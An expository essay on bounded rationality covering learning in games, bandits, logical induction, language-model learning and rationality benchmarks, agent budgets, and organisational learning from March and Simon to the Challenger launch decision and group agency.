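The result depends on the finer measure of regret. If only overall regret falls to zero, play approaches a larger set of outcomes, including some where a player would gain by replacing one particular action with another. Neither kind of learning guarantees a Nash equilibrium in every game or a good result for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

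Players' choices may also never settle. In the experiments in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs of people repeatedly played games in which each player had three options. Their average play was close to equilibrium, but the averages hid strong cycles in their choices.

### Exploring and exploiting

Unlike the investor, who hears every expert's forecast, most agents see only the results of their own choices. They must divide their efforts between exploiting the option that looks best and exploring others that might be better. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger, 2020) gives the example of an online shop that can display products it knows to be profitable or try others and learn from the response.

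The standard model is the two-armed bandit, named after a slot machine. Suppose arm A pays 1 with a known probability of 60%. Arm B pays 1 with a probability of either 90% or 10%, which the player considers equally likely. B's chance of paying on the first pull is therefore 50%, so if she has only one pull left, she should choose A.

With more pulls left, she can try B once, stay with it if it pays and go back to A if it doesn't. A payout makes it 90% likely that B is the good kind, which raises its expected payment to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After the first pull, she has an even chance of expecting 0.82 a pull or 0.6, an average of 0.71. Trying B costs her 0.1 on the first pull and gains her 0.11 on each later one, so it is worth trying if she has at least two pulls in total. Over ten pulls she expects 6.89, instead of 6 from always choosing A.

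Some mistakes under this plan are harder to correct than others. A good B fails on its first pull 10% of the time, and the player then gives up on it and never learns that it was good. If a bad B pays on its first pull, she keeps playing it, and later failures could correct her if she were willing to switch back. Learners who avoid whatever has disappointed them therefore tend to underrate options more often than they overrate them. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold stoves too.

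An agent can explore by choosing at random on a small share of occasions, or by favouring options whose value is still uncertain. A Boltzmann-rational agent also explores, because it never rules an option out completely. All three methods give up some immediate reward for information, so it makes sense to explore less as time runs out or the agent's estimates improve. Edward Thorndike's cats, which had to find out how to open a box from the inside, explored less as they learned what worked.

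### Facts an agent could work out but hasn't

An agent with limited computation can also be unsure of things that it could in principle calculate, such as the 87,653rd digit of pi. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the agent has to be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

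*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with one that a limited agent can meet. The agent posts a price between $0 and $1 for each mathematical claim and must buy and sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the claim is true, so the price serves as the agent's probability. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

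Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader can buy a share every day. Once the proof appears, each further share brings a sure profit of 50 cents, so the trader's total profit grows without limit. The agent's price therefore has to approach $1 to satisfy the criterion.

Prices also have to reflect patterns that nobody has proved. If no quick method predicts very distant digits of pi, about one in ten of them should be a 7. An agent that kept pricing claims that "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents would lose an average of 5 cents a share to a trader who kept selling them, so its price has to approach 10 cents. Similarly, if a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, the agent still becomes nearly certain eventually that the next output will be one of the three, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program.

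Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion by finding prices at which the traders it has considered so far would make no net trades. They call it impractical, because it wastes computation and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. The theory also deals with belief and leaves open how the agent should act.

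Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extended the approach to action. At each step their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
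- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of pi is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sure payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Following it always earns what it promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet earns 0.5 on average in tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same applies to hypotheses promising 0.499, 0.4999 and so on,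 so the estimate must approach at least 0.5.

The agent must therefore estimate about 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.4, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn an average of 0.55. It can do that only by almost always taking the bet in the first case and the sure payment in the second.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction at every step. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance over time, so the agent keeps retesting ones that failed before. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

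This standard differs from low regret because it counts only rewards that the agent actually receives. Suppose one option pays 0.5 and another pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 per round, because the other option was worth 1 each time. But if its program had chosen the other option, it would have received nothing. Under this standard, the agent learns to take the 0.5.

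Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which two no-regret learners cannot. But they can just as well end up close to any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself, so the theory is little help in predicting what they will do. Compared with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the theory offers a general way to build the agent but guarantees good behaviour only in the limit.

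### How language models learn

During training, a procedure adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word in a text, and the procedure corrects the model according to what actually came next. If the model gave the right word a probability of 20%, the procedure pushes that word's score up in proportion to the shortfall of 0.8. At 99%, the shortfall is only 0.01. This correction has the form of the prediction-error rule, although it spreads through the whole network. Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, which makes successful responses more likely.

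Most AI models' weights stay fixed while the models are in use, but a model can still adapt to the text in its context window. If a user shows it three invoices in an unusual format, it can write a fourth in the same format. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the window, whereas a person would probably remember some of the format a week later.

The two routes also differ in what a model can do with new information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same made-up facts either in the context or through further training. The models generally drew conclusions more flexibly from facts in the context. For example, they were better at reversing a relation, such as inferring "B is smaller than A" from "A is larger than B". After training, models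 could still make some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, shows that training a model on a text can teach it little of what the text says. A small model correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a set of passages without seeing the passages, and 33.5% after training on their text. When it had learned to write its own study notes and trained on those, it reached 47%. However, it got worse at questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones. People forget too, but they can usually learn a new fact without losing many old ones.

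In-context learners also face the choice between exploring and exploiting. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues had several small models from Google's Gemma 2 family play bandit games, with the results of earlier pulls in the context. The models tended to settle early on the arm with the highest reward so far and leave others untried. Reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more. Larger and newer models may explore better without this training, but in these experiments, how the models learned in context depended on how developers had trained their weights.

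## The limits of language-model agents

At least five things limit a language-model agent. Its context window holds a limited amount of text, and it gets limited computation for each answer. It gets information about its surroundings only through its tools. Its training rewarded some kinds of answer more than others. Somebody also has to pay for its work, usually by the token (a word or part of a word).

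### How far the limits move

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

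The rate varies widely around that average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another. The fall also seems to be slowing. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, in *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, reports that Epoch AI found costs fell by 66% a quarter at first but by 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates are equivalent to about 75-fold and less than fivefold a year.

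As prices fall, the same money buys more computation, so an agent can write out more reasoning before it answers or attempt a task several times. The extra computation doesn't necessarily make the agent good enough for a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on the group's own work tasks. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

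Agents can also fail because they misread what they see. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive visual puzzles of the kind websites use to tell people from programs. Every click and drag landed in the intended place, but 57% of failures came from misreading the picture, most often from misjudging depth. Seeing the results of their actions didn't correct this, because the models misread those too. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of 375. Misreading accounted for 39 of Gemini's 56 extra failures, so GPT-6 Astra did better mainly because it read the pictures more accurately.

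Notes in files can partly make up for a short context window, but it is harder to change what a model was trained to do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models look irrational because researchers judge them by different measures from the ones they were trained on. A model trained to predict text may be predicting it well even when it gets a probability puzzle wrong.

### Testing models for rationality

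Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave 20 models from 2022 to 2024 tests from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and the study of group decisions. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 and took the scores for people from earlier studies. On the cognitive science tests they also tried several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two of these, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, appear here beside two ordinary models:

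| Test | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing which cards to turn over to check an abstract rule | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning about causes | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Resisting the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All 17 cognitive science tests | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

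In one of the tempting questions, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. After how many days does it cover half the lake? The answer is 47, but many people say 24. This puzzle may have been in the models' training data, so Zhou and colleagues changed names and numbers in three of the tests. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.88, and most other models' scores changed little. The models are therefore unlikely to have merely memorised the answers, though they could still have learned the method from published solutions.

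The game theory scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark counts it as rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, or to give nothing to a common pot. A model can lose points because it failed to work out the equilibrium or because it was willing to cooperate. Models scored between 0.36 and 0.78, most of them below the human score of 0.72. The economics tests similarly count taking fewer risks as more rational, even in recreation, although someone who enjoys skiing isn't making a mistake by going.

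In the sample prompts, the researchers also ask the model to act like a survey participant or a human player, so a model that makes a typically human error may be doing what they asked.

### Models and people in two games

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 in two experiments that other researchers had run with people. In one, a modified game of rock-paper-scissors, a win with rock scored 4 points, any other win scored 3 and a tie scored 2. In equilibrium, a player chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. People and models both chose the three moves about equally often. This is weak evidence of irrationality in the models, because their instructions didn't list the payoffs and they had to learn them from the results.

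People and the models also played against two simple computer programs. After a win, the first program usually repeated its move, while the second usually switched to the move that its last one beats, for example from rock to scissors. People beat the first program by an average of 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by 4.5 wins but lost to the second by 6.4.

After a loss, the models tended to switch to the move that their previous one beats, which can explain both of their results. Suppose a model plays scissors and loses to rock. It then switches to paper, which beats the first program because that program repeats rock. But the second program switches to scissors, so the model loses again, and the same thing can happen in the next round. People used a wider mix of strategies and adjusted them to the opponent. The models hardly adjusted, though each played each program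 only three times, for 50 rounds.

The other experiment described the same one-round prisoner's dilemma in two ways. Players learned either that there would be one round or that the chance of a further round was zero. People cooperated 10% of the time under the first description and 9% under the second, while the models cooperated 16% and 33% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning a future made the models more cooperative.

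However, the models behind these averages differed widely. Claude 3.5 went from 37.5% to 100% and Claude 3.7 from 25% to 62.5%, while the other four models averaged about 9% under both descriptions, much like people. The effect therefore appears mostly in one company's models, and it would be a mistake to generalise it to all language models.

### Peak performance and consistency

A model's score on one attempt can make it look more dependable than it is. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked twelve models 226 questions about land change in satellite images, three times each. On mapping questions, the six leading models scored 6.8 points lower when they had to be right all three times than on a single try. On questions they could answer by calculating from recorded data, the drop was 2.4 points.

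This matters especially for agents, because their tasks have many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. It can do better by checking and repairing its work, if it notices the mistakes.

Trying again helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 of the satellite questions correctly on all three attempts, 13 on one or two, and 20 on none. It averaged 89% on a single attempt and answered 85% of the questions correctly every time. If it had been equally likely to make an error on every question and attempt, it would have answered only about 70% correctly all three times.

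Most of its errors were therefore stable, and taking the majority answer from three passes would raise its score by only one point, to 90%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave mixed results on 83 questions, and a majority vote would raise its score from 62% to 67%.

Stable errors are also hard to detect. When evaluators lack correct answers, as often happens in finance, they sometimes treat agreement between a model's answers as a sign of quality. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) points out that this method cannot detect a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

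Models' answers to opinion questions also vary. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models the same survey repeatedly. Two runs of the same model selected different options 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for two different models. Claude Opus 5's answers differed between runs 5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's differed 21% of the time.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) estimated beta, the precision of a Boltzmann-rational agent, from inconsistency in models' choices of which group to join. Choices became nearly random when the options differed in value by less than about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3. Guo and colleagues took the reciprocals of these thresholds, giving betas of about 6.7 and 4.5.

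These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since both models are several generations old. They also depend on how that experiment scaled value. The conversion is rough, because an agent with a beta of 6.7 would choose the better option 73% of the time at a gap of 0.15, which is well above chance.

### Where the errors come from

A language model's errors might come from the human text it learned from, from later training on human approval, or from something peculiar to machines. Errors that come from the text should resemble people's errors and be present before any later training. Errors that come from approval training should appear or grow when developers add that training. Errors peculiar to machines should turn up where people rarely go wrong.

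The misread pictures fit the last description best, because people can usually solve such puzzles, which is why websites use them. In *TuringSpace*, misreading caused 35 of the 63 failures even on puzzles meant to test reasoning by having the solver mentally rotate, fold or cut an object. It is hard to see how a model could have learned these mistakes from human writing.

Errors in judgement are harder to trace. Human text contains many wrong answers to the lily-pad puzzle, but also explanations of why they are wrong, and the models in the table got such questions right. A model's error resembling a human one is therefore weak evidence that the model copied it, especially when the prompt asks the model to play a person.

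Zheng and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to play alike. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4o and o1 made the same switch after more than 70% of their losses, while the two Claude models often made it even after winning. This suggests that developers' choices matter, but a company chooses both the text a model learns from and its later training, so the pattern doesn't separate their effects.

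A cleaner test would train copies of one model in different ways and compare them on newly written problems. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with its successor, which added training on human feedback. They plotted the scores but drew no conclusion, and their single pair of commercial models may differ in other ways. There is good evidence for machine-specific errors in vision, but the origin of errors in judgement remains open.

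### As rational as the budget allows?

Researchers often call language models boundedly rational. Zheng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use that term for departures from the best choice, whereas Simon used it for goal-directed choice within limits. Showing that a language-model agent makes errors doesn't show that it is as rational as its limited computation allows.

The strong version of the claim is bounded optimality, which requires that no other program on the same machine would do better. The fall in prices counts against it, because if a later model can match an earlier one's score at a tiny fraction of the cost, the earlier model was probably far from making the best use of its computation. Roodman and Bye found that the price of computation has dropped much more slowly, so cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall.

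Extra computation doesn't reliably remove errors either. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly below DeepSeek-V3 on the cognitive science tests despite reasoning for longer. In rock-paper-scissors, playing a different move after a loss would have taken no more computation, though working out which one to play might have.

Following *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, an engineer can use agency as a standard for designing and judging agents without claiming that current ones meet it. Applying the standard still requires a goal to measure agents against, and the behaviour that training rewarded may differ from what the user wants.

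### Writing budgets into agents

An operating system usually limits a program from outside, by stopping it when it uses too much memory or time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* proposes giving agents budgets that they can reason about. An agent can then use more of its budget on a valuable goal. When the budget runs low, it can simplify its approach or ask for more, rather than stopping halfway.

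*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) reports that in late 2025 two agents in a research system got stuck in a loop of requests for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The system had no spending limit and no rule for when to stop.

Ye and Tan's contracts specify an agent's inputs, required output, permitted tools, resources, deadline, test of success and reasons for stopping. A contract might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software, ten rounds of work and $5 of external costs, and it ends when any of these runs out. Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent succeeds when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a set threshold, which is an aspiration level that the user can write down in advance.

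An agent that delegates work cannot give its helpers more tokens in total than it has. With 100,000 tokens, it could give 40,000 each to two helpers, but not to three. In Ye and Tan's experiments, no delegation broke this rule, and contracts cut token use by 90% in tasks that agents worked on over several rounds. Any cap tends to reduce token use, so the saving means little unless we know how much it lowered quality. In earlier work they cite, telling models their token budget cut usage by 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

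Software outside the model has to track usage and enforce the limit, because models often exceed a tight budget even when it is stated in the prompt. A larger budget may not help by itself. Ye and Tan cite a 2025 study in which agents did no better when they were allowed more tool calls, but made good use of the larger allowance when they also had explicit information about their budget.

A spending cap also does little to prevent inexpensive harmful actions. An agent can delete a database with a handful of tokens, so its designer has to decide separately which actions it is allowed to take.

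## How organisations decide and learn

Organisations have long set limits on what each person may do. A bank clerk may approve small loans but must refer large ones to a manager, so the clerk needs to know only the rules for small loans. In his Nobel lecture, Simon described organisations as machinery for coping with people's limited ability to understand and calculate. Simonsen's *Simon, Administrative Behavior* quotes his earlier argument, from *Administrative Behavior* (1947), that "if there were no limits to human rationality administrative theory would be barren". The theory's only advice would then be to pick the option that best serves one's goals.

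### Dividing work and attention

James March and Simon developed this idea in *Organizations* (1958). An organisation splits a problem that is too big for one mind into smaller ones, and sets what each member pays attention to. A stock clerk might be told to order more paper whenever fewer than 200 boxes remain. The clerk watches one number and doesn't have to consider whether the firm should sell paper.

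Members also pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. A surveyor tells head office that the foundations are sound, and head office plans the building on that basis. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption. It saves much reading, but the surveyor's doubts may never reach the people who would have acted on them.

An employer who hires a secretary doesn't yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary doesn't much mind which ones. Simon argued that both therefore gain from an employment contract that lets the employer choose the tasks later, within limits the employee accepts.

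The way an organisation divides work also shapes how its members see a shared problem. In the 1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two agencies' heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims but kept arguing over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance. Neither could calculate what another dollar for supervision would achieve, so each judged spending by a smaller goal that he could observe.

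In a later study by Simon and a colleague, executives read a case about a company and named its main problem. Those from sales and accounting saw a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation. Each group may have been right about the part it knew best, but a firm that asked only one group would have got a partial answer.

*Organizations* became one of the most cited books in management research. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) notes that critics have found the book too general and some of its propositions obvious. But dividing a problem, at least, can help much more than intuition suggests.

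### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds a watch in one piece. If the phone rings before he finishes, the watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

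Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of interruption. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, of Simon's paper, shows that the arithmetic is wrong and gives a correct version. Let S(k) be the average number of steps it takes to get k parts together:

1. To add the last part, the watchmaker must first have k − 1 parts together, which takes S(k − 1) steps, and then complete one more step.
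2. That last step succeeds 99% of the time. If it fails he starts again, so on average he needs 1/0.99 tries.
3. Therefore S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1)/0.99. Starting from S(0) = 0, this gives S(k) = 100 × (1/0.99^k − 1).

Hora needs 10.57 steps on average for each assembly of ten, or about 1,174 for a watch. Tempus needs 2,316,257, about 1,970 times as many. Simon underestimated Hora's work by about half. He in effect counted five steps per attempt, the average number lost when the phone rings, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and take all ten steps.

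The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of interruption is 0.1% per step, then by the same formula Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, because he has 1,110 steps to Tempus's 1,000. Dividing the work adds steps but limits how much of it a failure can destroy.

The example also assumes that a watch divides neatly into groups of ten. Saltzer points out that designers may have to find the right division among thousands that look equally plausible, and that a division can prevent the system from doing something it needs to do. Milwaukee's playgrounds did not divide neatly, because the value of maintenance depended on how children used them.

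### Several goals, one at a time

Richard Cyert and March examined how firms live with such conflicts in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who bargain over its goals. This bargaining produces targets, typically for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Each target is an aspiration level, and the firm attends to the targets one at a time.

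Suppose a furniture maker misses its sales target and responds by keeping more sofas in stock. The next year its storage costs exceed their limit, so it cuts the stock. Nobody works out how many lost sales the savings on storage are worth. The firm avoids a hard calculation and an argument between departments, but it may alternate between raising and cutting stock for years.

Failure to meet a target prompts a firm to search for something new. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) summarises the rule that a firm searches more when its best known option falls below the target and less when it is somewhat above. A perfectly rational firm would search whenever it expected the benefit to exceed the cost, whether or not it had met a target. If two firms have the same prospects but different targets, Cyert and March therefore expect the one with the higher target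 to search harder, whereas perfectly rational firms would search equally hard.

In good times, firms tend to pay people more than it takes to keep them in the coalition, for instance through generous wages or dividends. Cyert and March called the excess "organisational slack". A firm can cut this slack to survive a bad year. If managers then find savings they could have made all along, the firm was not maximising profit before.

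On most days, people in organisations recognise a type of situation and follow the routine for it, without searching for alternatives. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use "routine" broadly to cover rules, technologies and strategies, as well as the shared beliefs that support them. An organisation becomes more likely to use a routine that has met its target and less likely to use one that has missed. Roth and Erev's players also repeat what has paid off, but organisations respond more to whether they succeeded than to how large the success was.

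### Knowledge that outlasts people

Routines can hold knowledge that no single member has. From the 1930s, researchers found that the labour cost of building an aircraft's frame fell with the number already built. If the first costs C(1), the nth costs about:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a)

With an a of 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost per unit by about 20%. If the first airframe takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The rate varies a lot between industries and products. According to Levitt and March, most studies find that a factory's total output explains more of the improvement than the experience of individual workers does. So some of the learning must be in things like tools, layouts and procedures, which stay when a worker leaves.

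March used a simulation to study how an organisation and its members learn from each other. In it, the world has 30 features, each of which is randomly +1 or −1. Each of 50 people has a random belief about every feature: +1, −1 or no opinion. The average person therefore starts out right about ten of them. The organisation has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts with no opinions. Two things happen in each round:

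1. Where the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p1.
2. The code moves towards the majority view among people who are right about more features than it is. If those who differ from the code on some feature outnumber the rest of this group by k, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k.

With a p2 of 0.5 and a margin of three people, the code changes 87.5% of the time. The code tends to improve because better-informed people are right more often than the code when they disagree with it. People improve by copying the code. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs and learning stops, even if some of those beliefs are false.

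March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. The final level of knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly and people learned slowly. People who adopt the code at once also adopt its mistakes, which leaves no differing beliefs for the code to learn from. A mixture of fast learners (a p1 of 0.9) and slow ones (0.1) also did better than a uniform group with the same average. But before beliefs converged, fast learners got most of the benefit from gains that came mainly from slow learners, so an individual has little reason to learn slowly.

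Agreement is most dangerous when the world changes. March gave each feature of the world a 2% chance of flipping each round. The code's knowledge rose at first, then declined until it was no better than chance, because everyone agreed and nobody could notice the changes. Giving each person a 10% chance of being replaced each round prevented this decline. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them happened to be right where the code was wrong.

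Organisational learning of this kind depends on the strong assumption that the organisation can identify people whose beliefs are more accurate than its code. A real firm often can't, and may promote people who agree with it. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which builds on March's original program, emphasises that a well-organised group can learn where isolated individuals cannot. In the simulation, though, nobody observes the world directly, so a person alone has nothing to learn from. The model gives a clear reason for protecting disagreement, but no estimate of how much a particular firm needs.

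Learning can also make performance more uniform. March showed that when an organisation has many rivals and only first place counts, it may gain by becoming less predictable even if its average result gets worse. A standard procedure that prevents bad results may also prevent exceptional ones, which suits a hospital pharmacy but perhaps not a laboratory racing to make a discovery.

### Competency traps and false lessons

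An organisation falls into a competency trap when its skill with an inferior method keeps it from getting enough practice with a better one. Suppose an insurer's staff process 9 claims an hour on an old system and could reach 10 at best. On a new system they start at 6 but could reach 14. Each month of practice on a system closes a quarter of the gap between their current speed and the most they could reach on it. After one month they would process 8 claims an hour on the new system, compared with 9.25 if they had kept the old one. After two months they would be slightly faster on the new system, at 9.5 compared with 9.44. If the insurer reviews the trial after one month, it will cancel it. Staff will then keep getting faster on the old system, so the new one will look worse by comparison in the next trial.

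Levitt and March add that such traps are less likely when the new method is much better or people master it quickly. The trap is related to the hot stove effect, because in both the learner stops trying an option too early. In this trap the early results are accurate, but the learner wrongly treats a beginner's performance as a measure of how well the method can work.

In superstitious learning, people feel sure they have learned something but have misread what caused the result. If demand is booming, almost any sales method will meet its target, and the firm commits to whichever it tried first. In a slump every method fails, and the firm drops one after another, including good ones. Targets can have the same effect. A shop that resets its target each month to the previous month's sales will beat it about half the time by luck alone.

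Promotion can produce false confidence in the same way. Suppose 64 managers each take one gamble a year with even odds. After six years, on average, one will have won every time. A company that promotes on results will choose that manager, who then has six years of apparent evidence that they can control risk.

Rare disasters are especially hard to learn from because organisations have so few cases to study. People also have reasons to argue about who was liable for an accident, which makes it harder to agree on its causes. Some organisations also study near misses. This gives them more cases, but they still have to decide whether a near miss shows that the system is dangerous or that its safeguards work.

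### Warnings before the Challenger disaster

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had seen damage to such rings after earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced their decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to support that judgement. They came to expect damage that they had first treated as a departure from the design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

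The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers reversed the advice. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following the rules. Earlier risk reviews had considered one warning after another and still approved flights, so engineers who raised a new warning had to argue against a record of approvals.

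The shuttle's 24 earlier safe flights were weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 38% of the time. The acceptable level of seal damage had also shifted with experience, much as an aspiration level does. That kind of adjustment works for a house seller, who can adapt his price to what buyers will pay, but relaxing the standard for a seal doesn't change the temperature at which it fails.

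In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska uses Vaughan's study to answer a critic who argues that AI makes organisations less able to question their own assumptions. Human organisations already suppress such questions, so she wants researchers to compare AI with how organisations actually decide. That comparison seems right, although a bad human record doesn't show that adding AI would improve it.

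### Three judges and a contract

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether a group can form consistent judgements just by combining its members' judgements.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain act and he did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
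|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes directly on the conclusion.

Changing the majority rule to some other threshold doesn't help. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way. For three judges the reason is short. Two votes either are or are not enough to settle a question:

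- **Two votes are enough.** The court accepts that the contract forbade the act and that he did it, but also that he is not liable, which is a contradiction.
- **Two votes are not enough.** The court must still answer every question, so the side with one vote wins. It then holds that the contract did not forbid the act and that he is liable, which is also a contradiction.

To be consistent, a group has to give up one of the conditions. Many would give up treating every question alike, and derive the conclusion from the group's judgements on the premises. The court then finds the defendant liable even though two of its three judges believe he is not. This difference is a reason to call the court a group agent, meaning an organised collective that forms judgements and pursues goals of its own.

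*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares group agents with AI systems. Both are non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect society, and both raise the question of who is responsible for what they do.

### Do only individuals act?

A sceptic can accept the logic of the three-judge example and still deny that the court is an agent. The sociologist Max Weber held that only individual people act, and that talk of what a state or company does is shorthand for what those people do. Judges vote, a clerk writes down the result and officials enforce it. The rule for combining votes is a tool that people made and could replace. Once we know what each person did and which rules they followed, there seems to be no further action that belongs to the court itself.

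An organisation can act only through people or software, but its decisions also depend on its rules. Someone who knows only the judges' opinions about the case can't predict the verdict, because the same opinions lead to either result depending on the procedure. Routines also persist after everyone who designed them has left. Even an explanation in terms of individuals has to include the organisation's rules that they follow.

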